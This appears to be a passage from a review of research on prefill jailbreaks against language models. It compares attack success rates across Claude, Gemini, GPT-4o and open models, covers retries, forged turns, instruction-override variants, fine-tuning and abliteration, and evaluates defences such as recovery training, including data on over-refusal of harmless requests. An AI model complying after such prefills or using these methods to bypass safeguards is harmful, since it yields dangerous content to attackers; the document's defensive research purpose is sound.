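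Zhang and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, RECAP did slightly worse than plain DAPO on five of six sets of harmful requests, none of which used prefills. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe replies to disguised requests in the WildJailbreak set from 82.8% with DAPO to 95.1%. Peng and colleagues had earlier reported that RECAP raised this share from 80.7% to 90.7% on a smaller Qwen3 model. RECAP's value on stronger models is still unclear, because the two studies used different base models and training data, and Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

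Models recover much less often when the manipulation is subtle. Zhang and colleagues prefilled two distilled DeepSeek models with reasoning that gradually introduced the harmful purpose and made the request seem less serious. The original models never recovered. After training with RECAP, they recovered in 2.0% and 10.5% of cases, and after training with Self-ReSET, they recovered in 23.5% and 37%. A model that reliably rejects an openly harmful plan may therefore still follow one that resembles ordinary analysis.

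The principle also applies outside safety. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the beginnings of failed solutions and reports that they get better at recovering from early mistakes in mathematics.

Other defences try to make the reasoning start safely. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes one that prefills the reasoning with a reminder about safety, but an attacker who runs the model can leave the reminder out. Another defence trains the model on a fixed passage of reasoning that leads straight to a refusal. In *ThinkSafe*'s tests, this training made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

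*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains the model to make a decision about safety before it starts to reason. A prefill can't change what the model computed before the prefilled text, but even a clear decision won't help if the model then follows the attacker's text.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary of it. The software that serves the model does the hiding, so it offers no protection once people can download the weights. On a closed service that hides the reasoning, an attacker would gain nothing from harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal. A provider that shows a summary would have to make sure the summary leaves out harmful details.

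When an API hides a model's reasoning, callers usually can't edit it either. DeepSeek's API has a field for the reasoning, which *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* used to insert its plans. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 have no such field, so the researchers put imitation reasoning at the start of the answer instead. This could still make an attack more effective, though Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost completely. Hiding the reasoning therefore doesn't stop attackers from trying this if the API accepts a prefilled answer.

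Hiding a model's reasoning makes its safety reasoning harder to imitate, because attackers can't read examples of it. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a model that refused had already written the harmful answer in its reasoning.

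## Success rates on closed models reached through an API

Published success rates for prefill attacks on closed models range from under 1% to 100%. Much of this range comes from how researchers ran and scored their tests, though the models also differ in how well they resist. Outsiders can't see the exact token sequence a closed model receives, so they can't always be sure the provider's software continued their prefill.

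### The Claude 2 and Claude 3 models

The 100% figure comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They attacked models from several developers and chose a method to suit each developer's API. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so they could search for a string that made the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Anthropic's API didn't return these probabilities but accepted prefills, so they could write the opening themselves.

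"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. By this measure, every Claude model attacked with a prefill, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eventually answered all 50 requests.

Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the prefill with a long adversarial prompt that forbids common refusal phrases and gives the model an outline to fill in. They put part of this prompt in the system message, where an application's developer normally gives the model its instructions, and the rest in the user's message. They also allowed up to 100 attempts at each request, which they call restarts. On the Claude models, a restart means sampling another reply to the same input.

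They also tested the prompt and the prefill separately to find out how much each contributed. The table shows the success rates according to GPT-4.

| Model | Prompt only, 1 attempt | Prefill only, 1 attempt | Both, 1 attempt | Prefill only, 10 attempts | Both, 10 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 54% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
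| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

(For Claude 3 Haiku with both parts and one attempt, the paper gives 96% in one place and 100% in another.)

On Claude 2.0, the prefill did not raise the success rate on the first attempt, because the prompt already worked for 92% of the requests. Most of that success depended on the system message, since the rate was only 6% when the whole prompt was in the user's message.

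The Claude 3 models almost never answered when given only the prompt, so the prefill was essential. On Claude 3 Opus, the prefill alone worked for 64% of the requests, and adding the prompt raised this to 76%.

On Claude 3 Sonnet, the two parts strengthened each other. If they had worked independently, the model would have resisted both with a probability of 0.98 × 0.66, or about 0.65, and the combined attack would have succeeded about 35% of the time instead of the observed 98%. This is probably because the prompt tells the model to begin with a particular agreement and then follow the outline. The prefill supplies that agreement, so following the outline is the obvious way to continue.

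Some of these models were also vulnerable without a prefill. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a string that worked against GPT-4 and added it to the prompt for the Claude models. The string got Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet to comply with every request within 100 attempts, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly every one. It never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus is therefore the clearest case in which accepting prefills exposed a model that had resisted other attacks.

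### How repeated attempts raise the rate

An attacker who can retry needs only one success for each request. If request *r* has a probability *p*ᵣ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected success rate after *n* attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_n = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[1-(1-p_r)^n\right]$$

The combined attack on Claude 2.1 succeeded for 14% of the requests on the first attempt, 64% within ten attempts and 100% within 100. If every request had the same 14% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed for about 78% of them (1 − 0.86¹⁰), and 100 attempts for practically all. A results table that counts any success within 100 attempts can therefore show a 100% success rate against a model that resisted 86% of first attempts.

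Retrying helps less when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt had a 28% chance of success for half of the requests and no chance for the other half. The first attempt would still succeed for 14% of all requests, but ten attempts would succeed for only about 48%, and further attempts could never raise the rate above 50%.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prefill alone succeeded for 36% of the requests on the first attempt and for 66% within ten attempts. If every request had a 36% chance of success on each attempt, about 99% would have succeeded within ten, but the attack failed all ten times for about a third of them. Adding the adversarial prompt raised the first-attempt rate to 100%, a much larger increase than retrying produced.

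Varying the prefill may not help. On Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that trying all three versions of a prefill agreeing to the request did about as well as using the single best one. They suggest that the versions were too similar to succeed on different requests. An attack that rewrites its prefill after each failure also gets many attempts, so a fair comparison would give a fixed prefill the same number.

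The success rate after many attempts matters most if the attacker can recognise a good answer and the provider doesn't intervene. Someone who runs a downloaded model can retry without anyone noticing, but an API provider can notice and suspend an account that has sent the same refused request 100 times.

### Replies that only look harmful

The 100% figure for Claude 2.1 is the least reliable of these results. When Andriushchenko and colleagues read the replies, they found that GPT-4 had mistakenly given several of them a perfect 10. In two examples, Claude 2.1 repeated the agreement and then copied the outline from the prompt without filling in the blanks, so the replies looked like instructions but contained no information. Making 100 attempts gives such scoring errors more chances to occur.

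Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored the replies with a simpler judge from Zou and colleagues, which looks for stock refusal phrases. The two judges sometimes disagreed widely:

- On Claude 2.1, with both parts of the attack and one attempt, the phrase-based judge counted 68% of the replies as successes and GPT-4 counted 14%.
- On Claude 3 Haiku, with only a prefill and one attempt, the phrase-based judge counted 24% and GPT-4 counted 64%.

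A reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless, which would explain the gap on Claude 2.1. It can also give a full answer along with a warning that contains one of the phrases, which may explain the gap on Claude 3 Haiku.

The choice of judge mattered much less when an attack succeeded outright. For ten attacks on other models, including Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rates were 100% with GPT-4 as the judge and between 86% and 100% with three other judges. The judges disagreed most when the model partly resisted, as in Struppek and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-Next Thinking.

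Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an answer correctly scored 10 may still not be useful, but note that an attacker can ask follow-up questions to get more detail.

### Newer models

The Claude 2 and 3 results are useful history but don't show how current models respond. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* is more informative about recent models. Besides its experiments with imitation reasoning, it tested prefills without an adversarial prompt. It sent 100 unmodified AdvBench requests to each of three models and added only a short agreement at the start of the answer. One version of the agreement was the same for every request, and the other named the request's subject.

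Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 1% of the 100 requests without a prefill, 78% with the general agreement, and 83% with the specific one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1% with either prefill. DeepSeek V4 Flash has public weights, but the researchers used it through DeepSeek's own API. It answered 19% with the general agreement and 56% with the specific one. Struppek and colleagues found a similar gap on large open-weight models.

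These rates don't depend on retries. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. If a model wrote more than a sentence of harmful content but then cut itself off, the paper recorded a partial success and left it out of the success rate. One of the researchers scored 100 replies by hand and agreed exactly with the judge on 92. These replies all came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the check doesn't show how well the judge scored the other two models.

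The Gemini result shows that a plain prefill could still bypass refusals in a major developer's model released in December 2025. But the model had few protections around it in this test. Google leaves the API's safety filters off by default for Gemini 3 models, and the researchers had to use a secondary interface because the main one no longer accepts prefills.

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have resisted far better than Claude 3 Haiku, which answered 64% of Andriushchenko and colleagues' requests after a single attempt with only a prefill. Both tests used requests from AdvBench and a prefill that named the subject. The requests and judges weren't identical, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

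This study didn't test Claude Haiku 4.5 with the adversarial prompt or repeated attempts, which had made a large difference with the Claude 3 models. With only one attempt per request, a 1% success rate is ambiguous. Every request might have a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each would break about 63% of them. Or one request in 100 might always succeed and the rest never, in which case retrying would achieve nothing.

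*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 may be better at detecting tampering with its reply. It cites research that found this ability inconsistent across models but emerging in recent Claude models. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and ordinary training on replies that start compliantly and then refuse could produce the same result.

Anthropic also tests its own models for this weakness. The system card it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 has a section on "jailbreak and prefill susceptibility", and *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* notes that the evaluation criteria for Claude Haiku 4.5 also include prefill susceptibility.

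### A security company's test

The security company Trend Micro reported much lower rates in 2026. Kien Do, a software developer there, added prefill attacks to AI Scanner, the company's product for testing models for weaknesses, and used it to attack models from several providers. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such tests are necessary, but most of the rates it published are low enough to make the attack look weak.

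The scanner used 14 versions of the attack to test whether a model would write malicious code or reveal its system prompt. Some versions were simple statements of agreement, like those in the academic studies. Others opened with a list or a block of code, contained an instruction to ignore earlier ones, or included a made-up earlier exchange in which the model had accepted an unrestricted role.

| Model | Route | Successes out of 420 | Success rate |
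|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |

Three more models scored 0%, but only because the services hosting them rejected requests that included a prefill, so these scores don't measure how well the models themselves resist the attack. Amazon's Bedrock service hosted two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. When Struppek and colleagues ran versions of these two models themselves, their best kind of prefill succeeded for over 90% of requests on each.

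The account of the test mentions 11 models but gives results for ten. It describes 30 requests for each of the two goals, which would make 840 probes per model with 14 versions of the attack, but it reports 420. It also doesn't explain how the scanner classified a reply as a success.

Do reports no results without a prefill. The invented exchanges accounted for most of the successes, and they would have put pressure on the model even without a prefill. Some prompts also included strings that an algorithm had optimised to extract system prompts. The success rates therefore measure the combined effect of these techniques, and the prefills' contribution can't be separated out.

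The goals also differed from those in the academic tests. In one success, the model wrote a short script that makes a web page display a message. This is a standard way to demonstrate a security flaw, and a model might write it for anyone who asks. In another, the model revealed a system prompt of two ordinary sentences and then invented configuration settings. Such a leak could matter to a company with a confidential prompt, but it isn't comparable to giving instructions for a weapon.

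Qwen3-30B-Instruct was nearly five times as resistant as Qwen3-32B, and Do concludes from this that instruction tuning protects models. Do calls Qwen3-32B a base model, but it has also been trained in conversation and refusal, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion. The two models also differ in size and design, and their results differ by 11 probes out of 420.

### Whether the service continues the prefill

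An API can accept a prefill without using it as one. When the last message in a request has the assistant role, the provider's software can do one of three things:

- It can leave the message open, which makes it a true prefill.
- It can close the message and add a new assistant header, which turns the attacker's text into a forged earlier turn.
- It can discard the message, in which case the model receives an ordinary request.

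The caller may get a normal response in all three cases. Wang and colleagues found that the same words work far better after the assistant header than before it, so a tester who mistakes a closed turn for a prefill would judge the model much more resistant than it is.

This may have happened with the GPT-4o models. According to Do, Azure accepted the prefills but the models "may backtrack". In one published example, the prefill had opened a piece of structured data and begun the text of its first field. A model continuing the message would have carried on inside that field, but GPT-4o opened a new piece of data with a differently named field, as it would at the start of a fresh reply. A model could also do this after a true prefill, so one example isn't conclusive, but it is good reason not to treat 1.4% as a measure of GPT-4o's resistance to prefilling.

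OpenAI's own API seems to rule out a true prefill. According to *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, its main endpoints make the model start a new response and ignore any assistant turn the caller supplies.

Researchers can use a harmless request to check whether a model continues a prefilled message or starts a new turn. If they ask for the days of the week and prefill "Monday, Tues", a model that continues the message should begin with "day", while one that starts a new turn will usually begin the list again or write a complete sentence. Testers could run this quick check before every set of attacks, since providers sometimes change how an endpoint behaves.

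### Putting the rates on a common scale

Trend Micro's percentages also measure something different from most academic ones. Trend Micro measured the share of individual probes that succeeded, averaged over strong and weak versions of the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, measured the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

The 420 probes probably consisted of 30 requests, each with 14 versions of the attack. If so, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash involved at least five requests, because each request could account for at most 14 successes, and they may have involved all 30. The scanner therefore succeeded at least once on somewhere between 17% and 100% of the requests. The same calculation gives a range of 10% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4, and at most 7% for GPT-4o-mini, which had two successes.

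Qwen3-32B allows a more direct comparison, because Trend Micro and Struppek and colleagues both ran this model themselves. Trend Micro's success rate was 3.3%. Struppek and colleagues' was over 96%, whether they prefilled the reasoning or skipped it and prefilled the answer, but they made 115 attempts at each request. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, at least one of 115 would succeed about 98% of the time.

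The way of counting could account for the whole roughly 30-fold difference between the two rates, but it probably accounts for only part of it. Some requests are harder than others, which makes retrying less effective than this calculation assumes. The best prefills were also probably stronger than a typical Trend Micro probe, and Struppek and colleagues counted harmful text in the model's reasoning as well.

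The same caution applies when comparing one generation of a model with the next. The attack success rate was 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Trend Micro's test and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, but this doesn't show that Google's newer model is easier to attack. The first figure averages 14 versions of an attack over requests for code and system prompts, while the second is for one well-chosen prefill on AdvBench. The rates of 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview are much better evidence that closed models themselves differ in how well they resist, because the same researchers gave both models the same requests and prefills, and both interfaces accepted the prefills.

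## Training models to refuse after a compliant start

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse from its first word and gives it almost no practice at refusing later in a reply. The most direct remedy is to give the model compliant openings and train it to continue them with refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Later methods extend their approach or try to get the same result in other ways.

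### How a safety recovery example works

To make a safety recovery example, a developer starts with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The example pairs the request with a reply made of the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, followed directly by the refusal. The cut often falls in the middle of a sentence, so the text may not make sense, and developers therefore have to construct these examples artificially.

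During training, the model receives the request and the harmful tokens as given, and only the refusal counts towards the loss:

$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The model therefore learns what to write after the harmful tokens, but not to write the tokens themselves. *k* is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise *k* is a random number from 1 to 100.

Training on refusals alone would push the model towards refusing everything, so Qi and colleagues added harmless requests *x*′ with the answers *y*′ that the original model had given to them. The full objective is

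$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with *α* set to 0.2. There were only 256 safety examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that the researchers had jailbroken by fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each weight update used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, so on average only eight of the 80 contained a harmful opening. Ten passes over the safety examples come to about 160 updates, a tiny amount of training by the standards of the field.

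| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The attack success rates in the table are for the same 330 harmful requests as before. The last two attacks don't use a prefill, but they also depend on getting the model past its usual opening, so it makes sense that a model trained to refuse after a compliant start would resist them better. The training also moved the model's predictions much further from the base model's at later positions in a harmful answer, as intended.

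The harmful openings used in training came from a jailbroken Llama-2, but the test prefills came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model had learned to do more than recognise one model's way of writing harmful answers. However, no test prefill was longer than 40 tokens, which is well inside the range used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the training works against prefills of several hundred tokens.

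The training seemed to reduce general helpfulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues had no access to the data Meta used to align Llama-2, so they trained the finished model further on their examples. They think it would be better to include such examples from the start.

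### What a refusal can leave in place

A low attack success rate measures what the model writes under ordinary sampling. According to *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026), harmful continuations can remain among the model's likely next tokens after recovery training, even when a refusal has become the most likely.

The paper traces this to the training target. The loss above depends on how probable the refusal is and has little influence on how the model ranks everything else. The paper's remedy, PRESTO (short for "prefill attention stopping"), aims to get the ranking right as well. It adds a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises the attention the model gives to the tokens of a harmful prefill. The model then has to refuse while drawing as little as possible on the text the attacker wrote.

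In Kwon's experiment, blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content but usually didn't restore a refusal. This suggests that attention to the prefill is a sensible place to intervene. PRESTO goes further by changing the weights, so the model can learn what to write instead.

Across three open-weight models, PRESTO improved the mean StrongREJECT score by up to 4.7 times compared with recovery training, under an attack designed to get round recovery training. StrongREJECT rates how much a reply would help with the harmful request, so lower scores are safer. The result is good evidence that recovery training left room for improvement. It is weaker evidence of how safe the models are after PRESTO, because 4.7 is the best case and a ratio doesn't show the final score. A fall from 0.80 to 0.17 and a fall from 0.08 to 0.017 are both 4.7-fold improvements.

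### Using the model's own refusal as the target

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* starts from the observation that the model already knows how to begin a refusal, and only fails to do so once a prefill is in place. Its method first gives the original model the request alone and records the probabilities for the first token of the reply, most of which go to refusals. It then gives the model in training the same request with a prefill of *k* tokens and compares its prediction at each position along the prefill with that recorded distribution:

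$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

Here *P*₀ is the original model and ŷ is the prefill. Reducing this sum trains the model to follow any number of agreeing words with the token that would have started its refusal. Unlike a recovery example, which teaches a whole refusal from one cutting point, this method teaches only the first token of a refusal, but does so from many cutting points. A small extra term trains the model on complete refusals to keep it from settling into compliance.

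The training prefills covered the 23 kinds that Struppek and colleagues catalogued. The test used 50 request-prefill pairs built from a different dataset, AdvBench. The prefill attack rate, which is the rise in compliance that the prefill causes, fell from 52% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma-3-27B. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 0.594 to 0.586.

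Three related methods failed. They train the model to keep its internal states the same with and without the attack, comparing them at the tokens the two versions share, which here are those of the request. A prefill comes after the request and can't affect its hidden states, so the comparison gives training nothing to correct. Matching attention patterns left the attack's success rate at 46% on Llama and 36% on Gemma. Matching the layers' outputs left it at 50% on Llama and raised it to 80% on Gemma.

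The two zeros warrant some caution. An attack that worked 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of failing on all 50 pairs. A model that refused every request would also score zero, and the prefill results don't include a measure of over-refusal, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't necessarily reveal.

### Varying the openings

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that small changes in wording or punctuation can make a prefill far more effective, so a model trained against a single opening might learn to reject only that one. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) guard against this by drawing from a pool of 86 agreeable openings, which range from formal to terse and include headings, numbered steps and blocks of code. Each harmful request gets a new random opening at every training step, and the model learns to follow that opening with the refusal it would originally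 have given. They tested the model on openings that weren't in the pool.

INSEP mainly defends against abliteration, and training the model to refuse after a compliant start is a secondary part of it. INSEP trains the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests to overlap along the refusal direction, so that removing this direction no longer stops the model from refusing.

With INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score under prefill attack fell from 0.101 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the MMLU score stayed the same. These are good results, but the undefended model's harm score was already low. The openings in the pool contain only agreement, while Qi and colleagues' examples contain up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. INSEP's results therefore apply to short prefills.

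Brugere and colleagues retrained six other defences at their published default settings and gave them the same test. None of the six had a training term for prefills. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway, had the best harm score, 0.002, ahead of even INSEP. But it also damaged the model, cutting the share of its replies that addressed the request directly from 99% to 83%.

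ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when its refusal direction is removed. It raised the harm score under prefilling to 0.528, about five times that of the undefended model, so training a model against one kind of attack can apparently make it more vulnerable to another.

### Training without any prefills

Some methods make refusals more robust in general, without showing the model a prefill. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) borrows a principle from engineering, where a system "fails closed" if it denies access when part of it breaks. Coalson and Hong argue that today's refusals fail open, because removing one direction from the hidden states is often enough to disable them.

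Their method builds in spares. It finds a direction that the model relies on to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and trains again. If the columns of a matrix *Q* span all the directions found so far, the training replaces each hidden state *h* on harmful requests with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

which is *h* with everything along those directions taken out. A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original. After ten rounds, the model should have several ways to refuse that don't depend on each other.

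By its own standard, this method worked almost perfectly on Llama-3-8B, where removing all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. Six jailbreaks that act through the prompt succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, but prefills of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded for 83.5% to 87.5% of requests.

Across the five models that Coalson and Hong tested, the method lowered the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but that average isn't typical of any of them. Llama-3-8B accounts for more than three-quarters of the 21.7%, and the other four models average about 6%. On the two Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, the rate never exceeded 5.5%.

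The Llama-3 result illustrates that a model can have many independent ways to refuse and still use all of them only at the start of its reply. Every refusal in this training begins at the first token, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to refuse after it has started to comply. This helps explain the failure on Llama-3-8B, but not the success on the other models. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training that includes prefills.

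Kumar and colleagues' staged version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses no recovery examples, although its preference pairs do use harmful texts as the rejected replies.

To put the pairs in order of difficulty, they have the untrained model answer each request and turn its answer, the safe reply and the unsafe reply into vectors *e* that represent their meaning. The score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

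A high score means the model's own answer already resembles the safe reply, so the pair is easy. Within each of the three stages, the pool of available pairs starts with the easiest and expands to include harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the pool starts nearly empty, about 71% of the stage's pairs are available by the halfway point.

The table shows the separate effects of these choices on the success rate of prefill attacks. The rates in every row but the first are averages over three training runs.

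| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (refusals removed) | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO, random order | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Three stages, random within each | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Three stages with a growing pool | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

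Sorting the pairs alone barely changed the rate for Qwen3-8B, but combining stages with a growing pool cut it by more than half. Over-refusal stayed near zero on all three models. The remaining rates are still well above the 3% to 5% that Qi and colleagues reached. The results aren't directly comparable because the models, prefills and judges differ. Still, nothing here suggests that better ordering can replace training a model to recover from a compliant start, though a developer could use both.

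The quality of the pairs may matter as much as their order. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check two popular public datasets before training. In one, it labelled 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe, because "preferred" meant only that a reply was the less harmful of two. In the other, it labelled 87.2% of the rejected replies safe. Training on the first dataset unchanged would often reward harmful text, and training on the second would rarely show the model a harmful reply to avoid.

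### More refusals of harmless requests

The small loss that Qi and colleagues found on AlpacaEval doesn't capture all the drawbacks of recovery training. Coalson and Hong used recovery training as a baseline on five models. They measured its effect on six prompt-based jailbreaks, on 50 harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. Each cell shows the result before and after recovery training.

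| Model | Average jailbreak success | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

Three of the five models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B went from answering nearly all of them to answering about a quarter. It still answered 96.8% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test like AlpacaEval can miss the problem. The harmless half of Qi and colleagues' training mix also consists of ordinary instructions, so it does little to help the model tell a borderline request from a harmful one.

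Gemma-2-9B kept answering everything, mainly because the training barely changed it. One jailbreak succeeded against it 82% of the time both before and after training. Only Qwen2.5-14B became considerably safer without refusing more, but its conversations got worse.

Coalson and Hong were testing a competitor to their own method, and they detected refusals by keyword, which can misclassify an answer that includes an apology. Their method also had an advantage on this test because it trained on 200 other XSTest requests. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B still answered 92% of the 50 test requests. This suggests that adding borderline harmless requests to the training mix could reduce over-refusal. Peng and colleagues included such requests when training reasoning models, and over-refusal fell.

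### Prefills that callers have good reason to use

A model that learns to ignore harmful prefills might also become worse at following useful ones. None of the results above measures this. The over-refusal tests use harmless requests without a prefill, so they can't show whether a recovery-trained model will still continue from an opening bracket or the first line of a function.

A harmless prefill that resembles the model's usual writing should still work after this training. When a model trains on a complete harmless answer, it learns to predict each token from all the ones before it, so the harmless half of the training mix gives it practice at continuing harmless replies from every point.

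The effect of training is less predictable when an opening appears mostly before refusals. In INSEP's prefill term, a refusal always follows an agreeable opening, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees such an opening, even if the request is harmless. This may not happen, because INSEP also trains on ordinary answers to harmless requests, and some of those may begin in a similar way. Researchers could test this by prefilling replies to harmless requests with the same openings and counting how often the model switches to a refusal.

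Some callers prefill a reply for a legitimate reason, to get past a mistaken refusal, and they can't do this if recovery training works. The model refuses because it has classified the request as harmful, and the training teaches it to keep refusing whatever the caller writes. If the training also makes mistaken refusals more common, as it did on three of the models above, these callers will be refused more often and won't be able to use a prefill to get around it.

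### How easily fine-tuning undoes the training

Anyone who can download a recovery-trained model can also train it further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and it then complied with 55.2% of the test requests. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 88.9% after the same fine-tuning, so recovery training weakened the attack but didn't come close to stopping it. When the harmful examples taught the model to comply only after a secret trigger phrase, the rates were 80.0% for the recovery-trained model and 90.9% for the original.

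Brugere and colleagues found even less protection in a small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score was 0.727 for the undefended model and 0.717 for the model with INSEP. All seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did worse than it.

Recovery training holds up better against accidental damage than against deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. After training on a set of dialogue summaries, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23.4% of harmful requests, while the recovery-trained version complied with 2.1%. For a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own product, this protection may matter as much as the resistance to prefills.

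Recovery training also makes abliteration harder. Coalson and Hong removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B, estimating it in two ways, and the model complied with 92.5% of harmful requests on average. With recovery training, it complied with 9.0%. The protection was much weaker on Gemma-2-9B, where the rate fell from 52.0% to 32.5%.

An attacker who has the weights can therefore get past this training, but has to assemble data and run a fine-tuning job instead of typing a sentence. The provider of a hosted model decides whether customers can fine-tune it and, if so, can control the training objective. With Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the fine-tuning attack with 100 harmful examples succeeded for 5.2% of requests on the recovery-trained model and 4.6% on the original model. The low success rates were therefore due almost entirely to the penalty.

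## Checks that catch a harmful reply while it is being written

Qi and colleagues tested recovery training with prefills of up to 40 tokens, but an attacker can write far longer ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* measures the effect of prefills hundreds or thousands of tokens long and describes a check, called ADA, that software can run while the model is still writing.

### Prefills of hundreds or thousands of tokens

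Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a GPT model's refusals. The modified model answered every request in four sets of harmful requests, and its answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. For a prefill of *d* tokens, the researchers took the first *d* tokens of one of these answers. The model under test continued from there, and they searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

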